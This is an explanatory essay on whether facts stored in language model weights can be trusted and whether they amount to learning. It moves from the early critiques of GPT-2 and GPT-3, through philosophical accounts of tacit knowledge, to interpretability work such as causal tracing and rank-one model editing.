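# Knowledge in neural network weights: whether it can be trusted and whether it is learned as humans learn

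## The two objections to early language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The network stores whatever it has learned about the world in those numbers, not in written statements. When the American company OpenAI presented two such models, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, critics raised two objections that people have since repeated about later models. The first is about trust: nobody should rely on the model, because nobody can inspect what it relies on. The second is that the model did not learn the way a person would, so what it has learned may not be what a person knows.

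### One sentence about Athens

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described giving GPT-2 the opening "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent". The model added "Greek", then a sentence about writing Greek since elementary school. Marcus was critical of GPT-2, but he granted that the leap from a place to a language looks astonishing, given that the program contained no database linking the two. The example is simple enough to explain most of the terms used in the two objections.

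GPT-2 works with tokens, chunks of text from a fixed list of 50,257. As Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model, the list starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and grows by merging sequences that occur often. A common word therefore tends to be one token, while a rare name falls into several pieces. The model's only job is to give every token on the list a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

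p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In the Athens example, the relevant factor is the probability of "Greek" given everything up to "fluent". The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations.

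The calculation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them, arranged in 48 layers, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. The activations are temporary. GPT-2 turns each token of the prompt into a list of 1,600 numbers, and every layer uses its weights to update those lists and pass information between them. By the last layer, the list for "fluent" contains some information from "Athens". Replacing Athens with Rome changes the activations, and the model continues with "Italian", as Marcus also found.

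The weights got their values in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. OpenAI collected 40 gigabytes of text from some 8 million web pages, choosing pages that had been linked on the discussion site Reddit and had received at least a little approval from its users. At each step, the training procedure compared the network's predictions with the tokens that came next and adjusted the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. No engineer entered the fact that people in Athens speak Greek, whereas in a conventional knowledge base a person or program would have entered it as a triplet of two things and a relation (Athens, main language, Greek). Anyone who doubted that entry could find it and change it without changing the rest.

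After pretraining, engineers can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often thousands for a single task, which changes the weights again. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned T5, a Google model pretrained largely by filling gaps in text, to answer questions without consulting any source. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* compares this to sitting a closed-book exam. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the version with 11 billion weights got 50.1 per cent right, and 60.5 per cent after further training on filling in missing names and dates.

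In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts examples into the prompt and leaves the last one unfinished, as in "Someone grew up in Rome and speaks fluent Italian. Someone grew up in Shanghai and speaks fluent Mandarin. Someone grew up in Athens and speaks fluent". The examples affect the model's activations only while it processes that text, so a new prompt starts without them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, was mainly about in-context learning and typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples at a time.

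GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, 175 billion, and its training text included 570 gigabytes of filtered web pages. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion whose participants found it remarkable that new abilities had come from scale alone. GPT-3 also recalled facts better. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, GPT-2 got 4.1 per cent right and GPT-3 got 29.9 per cent. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 71.2 per cent right without fine-tuning, slightly more than a fine-tuned system that could look things up.

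### The reception from 2019 to 2023

The public argument began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 and said that the company would withhold the full model for fear of misuse. That September *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) gave optimists early evidence that BERT, a Google model, could supply certain kinds of fact about as well as a knowledge base that standard software had extracted from text. Marcus published his Athens essay in January 2020 and, a month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which argued for building explicit knowledge and reasoning back into AI. GPT-3, released in May, divided even people who had liked GPT-2. The independent writer Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took it as evidence that networks become more general and more human-like simply by getting larger, whereas the blogger nostalgebraist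 (2020) saw "just a bigger GPT-2". Several philosophers also published replies that summer. In August Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told readers of MIT Technology Review in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that they could never really trust what the model produced. In May 2022 Marcus's *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3* reported a remark by the linguist Noam Chomsky, who compared GPT-3 as a theory of human language to a theory of physics that consists of the words "anything goes". Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that later models had already fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus agreed that correct answers had become more likely but held that the underlying problem remained. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi claimed that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, and Kodner, Payne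 and Heinz (2023) wrote a rebuttal, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. That July Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, listed sixteen things that a trustworthy AI ought to be able to do, starting with explaining itself.

### The objection about trust

Critics seldom laid the objection out as an argument. Put together from what they wrote, it runs like this:

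1. The facts a language model uses exist only in its weights.
2. Nobody can read a fact off the weights.
3. A source deserves trust only if someone can inspect or check its grounds.
4. So a language model does not deserve trust.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about how a given system works. It fits a model that answers only from its weights, with a small exception for whatever the user has put in the prompt. The premise needs a separate argument for a program that first searches a collection of documents.

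The claim that nobody can read a fact off the weights is also empirical, and the people who built the models were among the first to make it. Roberts and colleagues wrote that their model spreads knowledge over its weights "in an inexplicable way" and produces realistic-looking answers when it is unsure. Brown and colleagues listed among GPT-3's limitations that its decisions are "not easily interpretable". Another Google team, Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), went further in *Facts as Experts* and called such knowledge "inaccessible to inspection and interpretation". The claim that nobody had managed to read a fact off the weights by 2020 is weaker than the claim that nobody ever could.

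Someone examining a network's weights might want to know whether it links Athens with Greek at all, or where it learned that link. Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Search*, cared most about the origin of a model's knowledge. They called language models dilettantes because a model cannot support a statement by pointing to the documents it was trained on. Pretraining teaches it about sequences of words but loses the connection between those words and a particular document, with an author and a reputation. A method that located the Athens fact in the weights would not resolve this complaint.

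Premise 3 is philosophical, because surveys could establish whether people trust sources whose grounds they cannot examine, but not whether they should. Lenat and Marcus give the most demanding version. Doug Lenat had devoted much of his career to Cyc, a store of common-sense statements and rules in a logical language, from which a program draws conclusions step by step. They hold that a trustworthy AI can keep answering "Why is that?" until it reaches first principles or given facts, and that every item on the way has a known source. They admit that people do not usually hold one another to this standard, though scientists do, and so do patients facing a serious medical decision. In one of their examples, a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, and it cited a nonexistent article, naming a real journal and real authors. Such a confabulation, a fluent and specific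 claim without any basis, is worse than no explanation because it appears to give grounds.

Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) shared the worry but drew a narrower conclusion. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, they argued that a language model cannot replace an explicit knowledge base but could do a lot to help people build and correct one. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes the stricter view and holds that events since 2023 have confirmed Lenat and Marcus's position.

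The argument depends heavily on what "inspect or check" means. Inspecting the grounds of the Athens answer means looking inside the model for whatever produced it, whereas anyone can check the answer in an atlas. If trust requires inspection, the first two premises lead fairly directly to the conclusion. But if a good record of matching the atlas could be enough for trust, those premises are insufficient, and the critic has to explain why such a record is not enough.

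Marcus himself objected mostly that GPT-2 gave wrong answers too often and too unpredictably, and by 2020 he had tested its reliability to show this. In *The Next Decade in AI* he treats reliability as necessary for trust, though not sufficient. Marcus and Davis added that rewording a question would often get the right answer out of GPT-3, but that a user cannot tell in advance which wording will work. By the reliability standard, an error-prone database can't be trusted either, even though anyone can read it. Critics therefore had two objections to trusting these models, one about opacity and one about error, and they often raised both together.

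### The objection about learning

A machine could learn exactly as a child does and still be unreadable, and a printed encyclopedia is open to anyone's inspection and learns nothing. The second objection therefore needs premises of its own:

1. Human learning has certain marks.
2. Language models lack those marks.
3. So what language models acquire is not what a person learns.

Of the ways early language models differed from human learners, critics and builders agreed most readily on how much data the models needed. Kodner and colleagues begin their reply to Piantadosi by noting that people acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than a large model needs. Brown and colleagues had already conceded that GPT-3 was pretrained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

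Another proposed mark is the ability to infer a general rule from a few cases. Marcus illustrates it with binary numbers. The learner sees 0010 paired with 0010, 1000 with 1000, and two more such pairs, all ending in 0. People conclude at once that the output copies the input, and given 1111 they answer 1111. A multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, typically answers 1110. It copies new numbers correctly if they end in 0, but because the last digit was always 0 in training, it keeps producing 0 there. GPT-2 is a more elaborate kind of network, so this result may not apply to it.

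Marcus and Davis mainly object that GPT-3 learns how people use words in relation to other words, and nothing about the world those words describe. They gave it a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They think it did so because similar phrases often follow passages about people who cannot smell what they are drinking. Someone who had learned about grape juice would have asked whether the mixture was dangerous.

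Whether models lack these marks is an empirical question, and defenders disputed it from the start. Gwern pointed to in-context learning, in which GPT-3 could take up a new task from a handful of examples. This looks more like human learning than like the training of older networks, which needed thousands of examples. nostalgebraist was unsure that this was learning at all. In the arithmetic tests GPT-3 got 50 worked examples, and nobody who can add needs that many to see that the task is addition. Perhaps the examples only indicated which of its existing skills the model should use. The blogger was more impressed by a small experiment in which GPT-3 read a definition of an invented word, "farduddle", and then used it in a new sentence, and wondered why the paper made so little of it. Brown and colleagues left the question open, saying that the answer probably varied from task to task and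 that it is not clear what people learn from scratch either.

The claim that human learning has certain defining features is only partly empirical. Psychologists can measure how much speech a child hears, or how many examples an adult needs before seeing a rule, but they cannot determine by experiment which of these features are essential to human learning and which are incidental. People who disagree about how much of the mind is innate will also disagree about which features belong on the list.

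The step to the conclusion is also philosophical. It moves from premises about how a person or a model comes to have something to a conclusion about what they then have. One person may know that Athenians speak Greek from having lived in Athens and another from having read it once in an atlas, but most people would say that the two know the same fact. To support the conclusion, a critic has to show that the difference between how a child learns and how GPT-2 does, unlike the difference in this example, changes what they end up with.

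## Explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge

GPT-2 contained no written statement that people in Athens speak Greek. Its critics and defenders agreed on that, but disagreed about whether it could have the fact in some other way. People seem to know grammar this way. A child who says "the key is" and "the keys are" follows a rule of English that she could not state. In the late 1980s, philosophers and psychologists argued about the same possibility in much smaller neural networks. The attempt to explain the mind with such networks was then called connectionism. With their definitions, we can say what a language model would need inside it to have a fact without storing a sentence that states it.

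### Three grades of knowing a rule

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies distinguished a strong, a weak and an intermediate sense in which a system can know a rule. Budding (2025) applies Davies's account to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. A rule in this sense can be a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which links the many ways of asking where the tower stands to one answer.

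Explicit knowledge is knowledge in the strong sense. The system stores a statement of the rule, retrieves it when needed, and gives its answer because of what it retrieved. Lenat's Cyc works this way. The knowledge is explicit even if the program's owner keeps the database secret.

Mere conformity is the weak sense, in which the system behaves as the rule describes, whatever the reason. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity in this sense. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, which may conform to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears mean a dog. If all the cats in its pictures also have slit pupils and all the dogs have round ones, the network conforms equally well to a rule about pupils, and its correct answers are no reason to credit it with one rule over the other.

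A system has tacit knowledge of a rule, in Davies's sense, if it stores no statement of the rule but a single thing inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour in every case the rule covers. Implicit knowledge is broader. It includes anything that shapes what a system does without being a separate, readable statement, whether or not the different cases share a single cause.

A database with the entry (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris) has explicit knowledge of where the tower is. A network might instead learn to answer thirty questions about the tower's location by building a separate route from each question to "Paris". Its answers would all conform to the fact, but nothing in the network would correspond to the fact itself. Cutting one route would spoil only one answer, and there would be no particular reason to expect a correct answer to a new wording. A different network might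 send all thirty questions through one mechanism, so that damage to it would spoil every answer. On Davies's account, this second network has tacit knowledge of the tower's location.

A speaker who follows a grammar she cannot state is harder to classify. She makes verbs agree with their subjects, for example, but can't recite the rule. Noam Chomsky proposed that tacit knowledge explains this ability. On Davies's definition, though, she has tacit knowledge of the rule if one mechanism in her brain handles agreement in all her sentences. If she learned each phrase separately, she only conforms to the rule, even though her speech may sound the same.

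The distinction matters for the claim that nobody can read a fact off a model's weights. Budding points out that a rule might count as tacit because finding it takes tools and a lot of interpretation, or because no description could express what the structure does, even in principle. The fact would stay permanently hidden only in the second case. Budding adds that even then much depends on vocabulary, because a structure with no everyday description may have a technical one.

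### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

Davies set three conditions, which he called semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Budding explains them with an imaginary network with only two possible outputs, "Paris" and "Berlin". Its inputs are unfinished sentences about tourist attractions, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and "The Brandenburg Gate is located in".

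Semantic description requires that the inputs and outputs stand for something. It also allows inputs to be grouped by meaning, so that sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location form one group and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate's form another. Budding thinks that language models easily meet the requirement, since words refer to things by convention. Marcus and Davis could reply that the convention belongs to the people who read the words. Davies did not explain what standing for something involves, so a model could meet the requirement and still be open to Marcus and Davis's complaint that it learns about words and not about the world.

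The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires the causes inside the network to follow the grouping by meaning. Davies asked whether some component operates as "a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions", meaning the steps from various inputs to their outputs. One such factor should help produce every answer about the Eiffel Tower, and another every answer about the Brandenburg Gate. A cause shared by all the answers, such as the computer's power supply, does not qualify. The common factor does not have to mean anything to a human observer.

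Syntactic structure connects the other two. Davies used "syntactic property" to mean a physical property of an input that determines what the input goes on to cause, much as the shape of a key determines which lock it opens. The term does not refer to grammar here. All the inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share such a property, or the network could not send them to the same mechanism. A unit that becomes active for every sentence about the tower, and for no others, would be enough. In an ordinary database, the shared property is the string of characters "Eiffel Tower".

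### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

Davies concluded that networks with distributed representations lack syntactic structure, and therefore lack tacit knowledge. In a distributed representation, many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. Davies took his reason from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whose *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) took up a suggestion that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had made in a debate four years earlier. The suggestion was to find a network's representation of coffee by taking its pattern of activity for a cup with coffee and subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee.

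Suppose the units stand for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour", "upright container with a handle" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". The subtraction removes the handle but leaves the liquid touching porcelain, so the remainder represents coffee in the context of a cup. Doing the same with a can, a tree or a man gives quite different remainders, so no single pattern represents coffee in every context. Davies inferred that inputs about coffee share no property that could cause them all to be processed by one mechanism.

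Smolensky drew a more hopeful conclusion from his own example. The various coffee patterns overlap, like the features of family members, and he held that this overlap causes the network to process them similarly. Approximate sameness then plays nearly the same role in a network as exact sameness plays in a system of symbols.

He was partly answering an attack on connectionism by Pylyshyn and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, also from 1988. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued that thought is systematic, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If thoughts have parts, as sentences do, this is to be expected, because the two thoughts use the same parts in a different arrangement. If a thought is just a pattern without parts, a mind could have one ability without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw the same difficulty with inference. From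 "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" a person can conclude that Mary went to the store, because the second sentence is part of the first, and the same step works for any two sentences joined by "and". They said that a network that makes this inference will typically do so because the premise and the conclusion went together in its training.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered whether a network could represent thoughts as sets of features. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally might consist of John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. But the same set fits the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specific features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would remove most of the confusion, but the network would need about as many features as there are sentences. They cited an estimate by the psychologist George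 Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The other remedy is to give the features a grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to that, but a network built this way would only implement the symbolic system that connectionists hoped to replace.

Smolensky replied that all this applies to networks in which a single unit stands for a whole thought. A distributed pattern does have parts, although context alters them and their boundaries are blurred. That answers the charge that networks have no parts, but it doesn't explain how a network keeps track of who loves whom. Nothing in his example of a cup of coffee corresponds to swapping John and Mary, and Smolensky acknowledged that many difficult problems remained in representing complex structures. Today's language models easily distinguish "John loves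 Mary" from "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument allowed for this, because a network could do it by implementing symbols. The models' success alone therefore doesn't show which side was right about how networks work.

### Whether nearness is enough

Budding accepts that language models do not represent similar inputs by identical patterns and proposes a weaker version of syntactic structure, in which inputs with similar meanings need only lie close together in the model's vector space. GPT-2 represents a token as a list of 1,600 numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions. Two points are close if their numbers are similar. Training tends to bring words that occur in similar contexts closer together. Budding argues that this lets the model recognise related inputs and leads it to process them similarly. The supporting evidence comes from model editing.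 When researchers changed a model's answer about one fact, its answers to reworded questions usually changed too.

Budding attributes most of this to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. In GPT-2, however, that layer gives the token for "coffee" the same list in every sentence and adds a second list that depends only on the token's position. At this layer, then, inputs that contain the word share almost exactly the kind of property that Davies wanted. Later layers mix in the context, and the patterns diverge as Smolensky described. Inputs that refer to the Eiffel Tower without naming it may not share any token that identifies it. Nearness would therefore have to be in the later layers to help.

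Even there it does not guarantee a shared cause. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both European landmarks that turn up in the same travel guides, so their points may well be close together, yet the model has to send them to different cities. A small made-up example shows the trouble. Let four units stand for "brown", "burnt smell", "touching porcelain" and "touching steel":

- coffee in a china cup: (1, 1, 1, 0)
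- coffee in a steel flask: (1, 1, 0, 1)
- water in a china cup: (0, 0, 1, 0)

The cup of coffee differs from both the flask of coffee and the cup of water in two places, so it is equally far from each. A unit in the next layer could multiply the four numbers by the weights 1, 1, 0 and 0, add the results, and become active if the total is above 1. The totals are 2 for the cup of coffee, 2 for the flask of coffee and 0 for the cup of water. The unit is therefore active for coffee in either container and inactive for water, although distance alone would not group them this way.

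This counts against Davies as much as against Budding. The two coffee patterns differ, but they share an exact physical property that determines what happens next, a weighted sum above 1. Davies was too quick to infer from the variety of patterns that no such property could exist. The patterns are treated alike because of the next layer's weights, and the nearness of the patterns at most makes such weights easier to learn. Budding's weaker condition therefore does not serve the purpose Davies had for the original. Budding's conclusion can still hold without it, provided that experiments show directly that one cause lies behind all the inputs about a fact.

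The repair makes the requirement of syntactic structure rather easy to meet. Any inputs that set off the same mechanism share at least the property of setting it off, so a network that passes the test of causal systematicity will also meet this requirement. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* makes a related criticism, that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to show that a system thinks in something like a language. It also objects that his criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, which list an answer for every input. That seems wrong for a network that can handle new inputs.

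### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that distributed networks cannot provide a separate cause for each fact, which is a different demand from a shared cause for each fact. They began with how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and it makes sense to ask which one did. People treat beliefs as separate items with a meaning, each of which can affect a person's thinking on one occasion and not on another. They called this assumption propositional modularity.

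They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions, ten true and six false. It had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, with only about 70 adjustable numbers. Sixteen ones and zeros represented each proposition, the first eight for an animal and the last eight for what it has. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every truth, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for every falsehood, such as "Fish have fleas". The network had learned more than a list, because it also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which had been in its training.

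Next they trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a conventional database, this would add one entry. The two networks, however, differed in many places, and none of the differences could be singled out as the belief about fish eggs. The networks also had no identifiable feature in common, in connectionist terms, that corresponded to having stored "Dogs have fur". Smolensky's account of connections helps explain why. He compared each connection to a soft constraint that one unit should be active if another is. Other constraints can override any single one, so the network's answer depends on the whole set and can't be traced to one stored proposition.

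Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, then beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them do not exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* replies that even this is too strong, since tables exist even though quantum physics does not support the everyday notion of a table.

One objection was that the beliefs might be the patterns of activity in the four middle units, which differed from one proposition to the next. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing that input, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they are thinking about something else. Similarly, a lasting fact in a language model would have to be in the weights, not the activations. A harder objection to answer was that networks might store separate facts the way a word processor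 stores sentences. It may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still delete that one sentence and leave the rest intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but in 1990 they could fairly say that the burden of proof was on the other side.

Their experiment is also weaker evidence about Davies's tacit knowledge than it may seem. Network A had only one input for each proposition. Nobody could put "Dogs have fur" to it in different words, so the experiment couldn't test whether a single cause lay behind its responses to all the wordings. Comparing the weights of two trained networks is also a poor way to look for separate facts. A better way would be to change something inside one network and see which of its answers change.

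### Quine's challenge

Intervening in this way is also the standard reply to an older objection. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker follows when several sets of rules describe her speech equally well and she cannot state any of them. Unusual cases sometimes help, as a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show whether the picture-sorting network uses ears or pupils. But Quine's question remains when two rules agree on every possible case. For example, one calculator might double a number by multiplying it by two and another by adding it to itself. Their answers would be identical, but disabling the multiplying circuit in each would show which one uses it to double.

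Davies and the philosopher Gareth Evans both proposed to settle such questions by looking at causes. In Budding's imaginary network, an experimenter could alter the suspected common factor so that "The Eiffel Tower is located in" leads to "Berlin". The answers to all the other sentences about the Eiffel Tower will also change if the network has one cause for the whole group, but only one answer will change if it has memorised each sentence. The experimenter also has to check an unrelated sentence with the same answer, such as one about the Sacré-Cœur, which is in Paris too. If that answer also becomes "Berlin", the alteration has affected something more general than the fact about the tower, perhaps the output "Paris" itself.

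A network can conform to rules without having tacit knowledge of them. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) sets out a standard connectionist view on which a grammar, or any similar body of rules, describes an idealised part of what a network does, but explicit or tacit knowledge of those rules does not explain the network's behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" model in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the rules. Experiments are needed to find out which description fits a given network.

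A failed search proves less than a successful one because networks are often redundant. As Budding notes, an experimenter who alters layers one at a time could miss a cause spread over several of them. A successful intervention can show that one thing causes all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, but not whether that thing amounts to "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" or to "texts about the Eiffel Tower tend to mention Paris", because both descriptions predict the same changes in the answers. This leaves unsolved the part of Quine's problem that matters most to someone who thinks that language models learn only about words.

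### Why some philosophers will not call it knowledge

Philosophers have often taken knowledge to require justified true belief, and tacit states may not be beliefs. To believe that Paris is the capital of France, a person needs some idea of what France is and what a capital is. But a speaker can follow the rule that verbs agree with their subjects without having the idea of a grammatical subject. She is also unaware of the rule and uses it only to form and understand sentences. Evans, and later Davies, pointed out that a belief can serve many more purposes. Clouseau, for example, can use his belief about the morning train to catch a liar, plan a journey or start a conversation.

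The point about versatility counts more strongly against tacit rules of grammar than against tacit facts, because a language model may use the location of the Eiffel Tower in a quiz, a travel plan or a short story. It remains open whether that is enough for belief, and whether a good record of correct answers could replace justification. Budding sets the dispute aside and uses the word "knowledge" mainly because Davies and AI researchers do. The argument depends only on there being a structure inside the model that causes its answers and helps to explain them.

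A simpler problem is that Davies's conditions do not require truth. A network with a single mechanism that answered "Rome" whenever it was asked where the Eiffel Tower is would meet them just as well as one that answered "Paris", but nobody would ordinarily say that the first network knew where the tower was. A critic can therefore accept that a language model has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense and still have no reason to trust what it says.

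## How a fact is spread across a network's weights

Since 2020, researchers have run experiments on language models that can test for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. They trace which internal numbers produce an answer, then rewrite weights to change that answer. The results are easier to understand if you know how a network can store many facts in the same numbers.

### More features than dimensions

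In a distributed representation, each unit serves many items, but the items can still be kept separate. Suppose a network has two units and registers whether a text is about France and whether it is about food. A text about France sets the units to (1, 1), one about food sets them to (1, −1), and one about both sets them to the sum, (2, 0). Both units respond to both features, but half their sum always gives the amount of France, and half their difference gives the amount of food. Anyone who knows the two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), can therefore read the features without error, even though the representation is completely distributed.

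This works because the two directions are perpendicular. Two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, and the 1,600 numbers that GPT-2 keeps for each token have room for only 1,600. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. Two directions picked at random in 1,600 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1600, or 0.025, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Reading one feature then picks up about 2.5 per cent of any other active feature. These errors partly cancel, so 16 other active features produce a total error of about 10 per cent, and 400 produce about 50 per cent. Superposition therefore causes little error when few features are active at once, and most sentences are about only a few things.

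### Feed-forward layers as memories

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token to another. The feed-forward part then processes each token's list of numbers separately, and it holds about two-thirds of the layer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that it works as a memory:

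FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the token's list of numbers, each row of the matrix K is a key, and the matching row of V is that key's value. The layer multiplies x by each key to get a score, and the function f sets negative scores to zero. The layer then multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys in each layer and picked 160 keys at random. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text with the highest scores and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word in its key's highest-scoring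 example up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance.

No single memory holds a fact the way a database entry does. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the memories in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from that of every individual memory in it, so the prediction came from the sum of the memories' outputs. Researchers still use this account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the feed-forward part as a module for retrieving knowledge and compares its memories with the features that a separate interpretation tool extracts.

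### Two facts in two weights

Sharing weights causes trouble when someone tries to change one answer. For example, a row of two weights, w = (1, −2), multiplies each number in an incoming key by the matching weight and adds the results. The key (1, 0) gives 1, and the key (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The row stores both answers, although −1 appears nowhere in it.

Now suppose an engineer wants the first answer to be 3. Adding (2, 0) to the row makes it (3, −2), and the key (1, 0) then gives 3. But the edit also changes the answer for the key (0.6, 0.8) from −1 to 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2. This side effect is called interference. It happens because the two keys overlap, with a dot product of 0.6, so changing the first answer by 2 changes the second by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the keys were perpendicular, the second answer would have stayed the same.

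Adding (2, −1.5) also works. The row becomes (3, −3.5), so the first key gives 3 and the second still gives 1.8 − 2.8 = −1. Someone who looked only at the first answer could not tell which change was better. To find the change that leaves the second answer alone, the engineer has to know the second key.

Even this clean change fails when the row stores a third answer. The key (0, 1) originally gave −2, and the change moves its answer to −3.5. To leave both other answers alone, a change would have to be perpendicular to both of their keys, and in two dimensions only (0, 0) is, which changes nothing. The engineer can choose which answers to disturb and by how much, but can't change the target answer without changing at least one other.

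### Causal tracing

A real model has dozens of layers, so an engineer must first decide which weights to change. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made that decision with a method they called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter records all its activations.
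2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one recorded activation, the list of numbers for one token at one layer, and lets the model continue.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored activation carries information that the answer depends on. The experimenter repeats the third run for each token at each layer.

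Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just one of the hundreds of activations, the one for the last token of the subject's name at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of the feed-forward parts recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention parts only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention later copies the needed information to the last token of the sentence.

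### Rank-one editing

Activations last only as long as the prompt, so tracing them does not show how the weights store anything. To test that, Meng and colleagues rewrote the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes one matrix in the feed-forward part of one middle layer. It treats the matrix as a larger version of the two-weight row, which turns each key k into a value v:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

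- W is the old matrix and Ŵ the new one.
- k\* is the key for the subject, found by averaging the layer's activations at the last token of the name over a set of short, random lead-in texts.
- v\* is the value that would make the model give the new answer. A search adjusts a trial value until the new answer becomes likely, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
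- C records which keys the layer usually receives and how they overlap. It is the product KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys, and the experimenters estimated it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is the gap between the value wanted and the value the matrix gives now, scaled so that k\* produces exactly v\*.

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The edit is "rank-one" because every row of the matrix changes by a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

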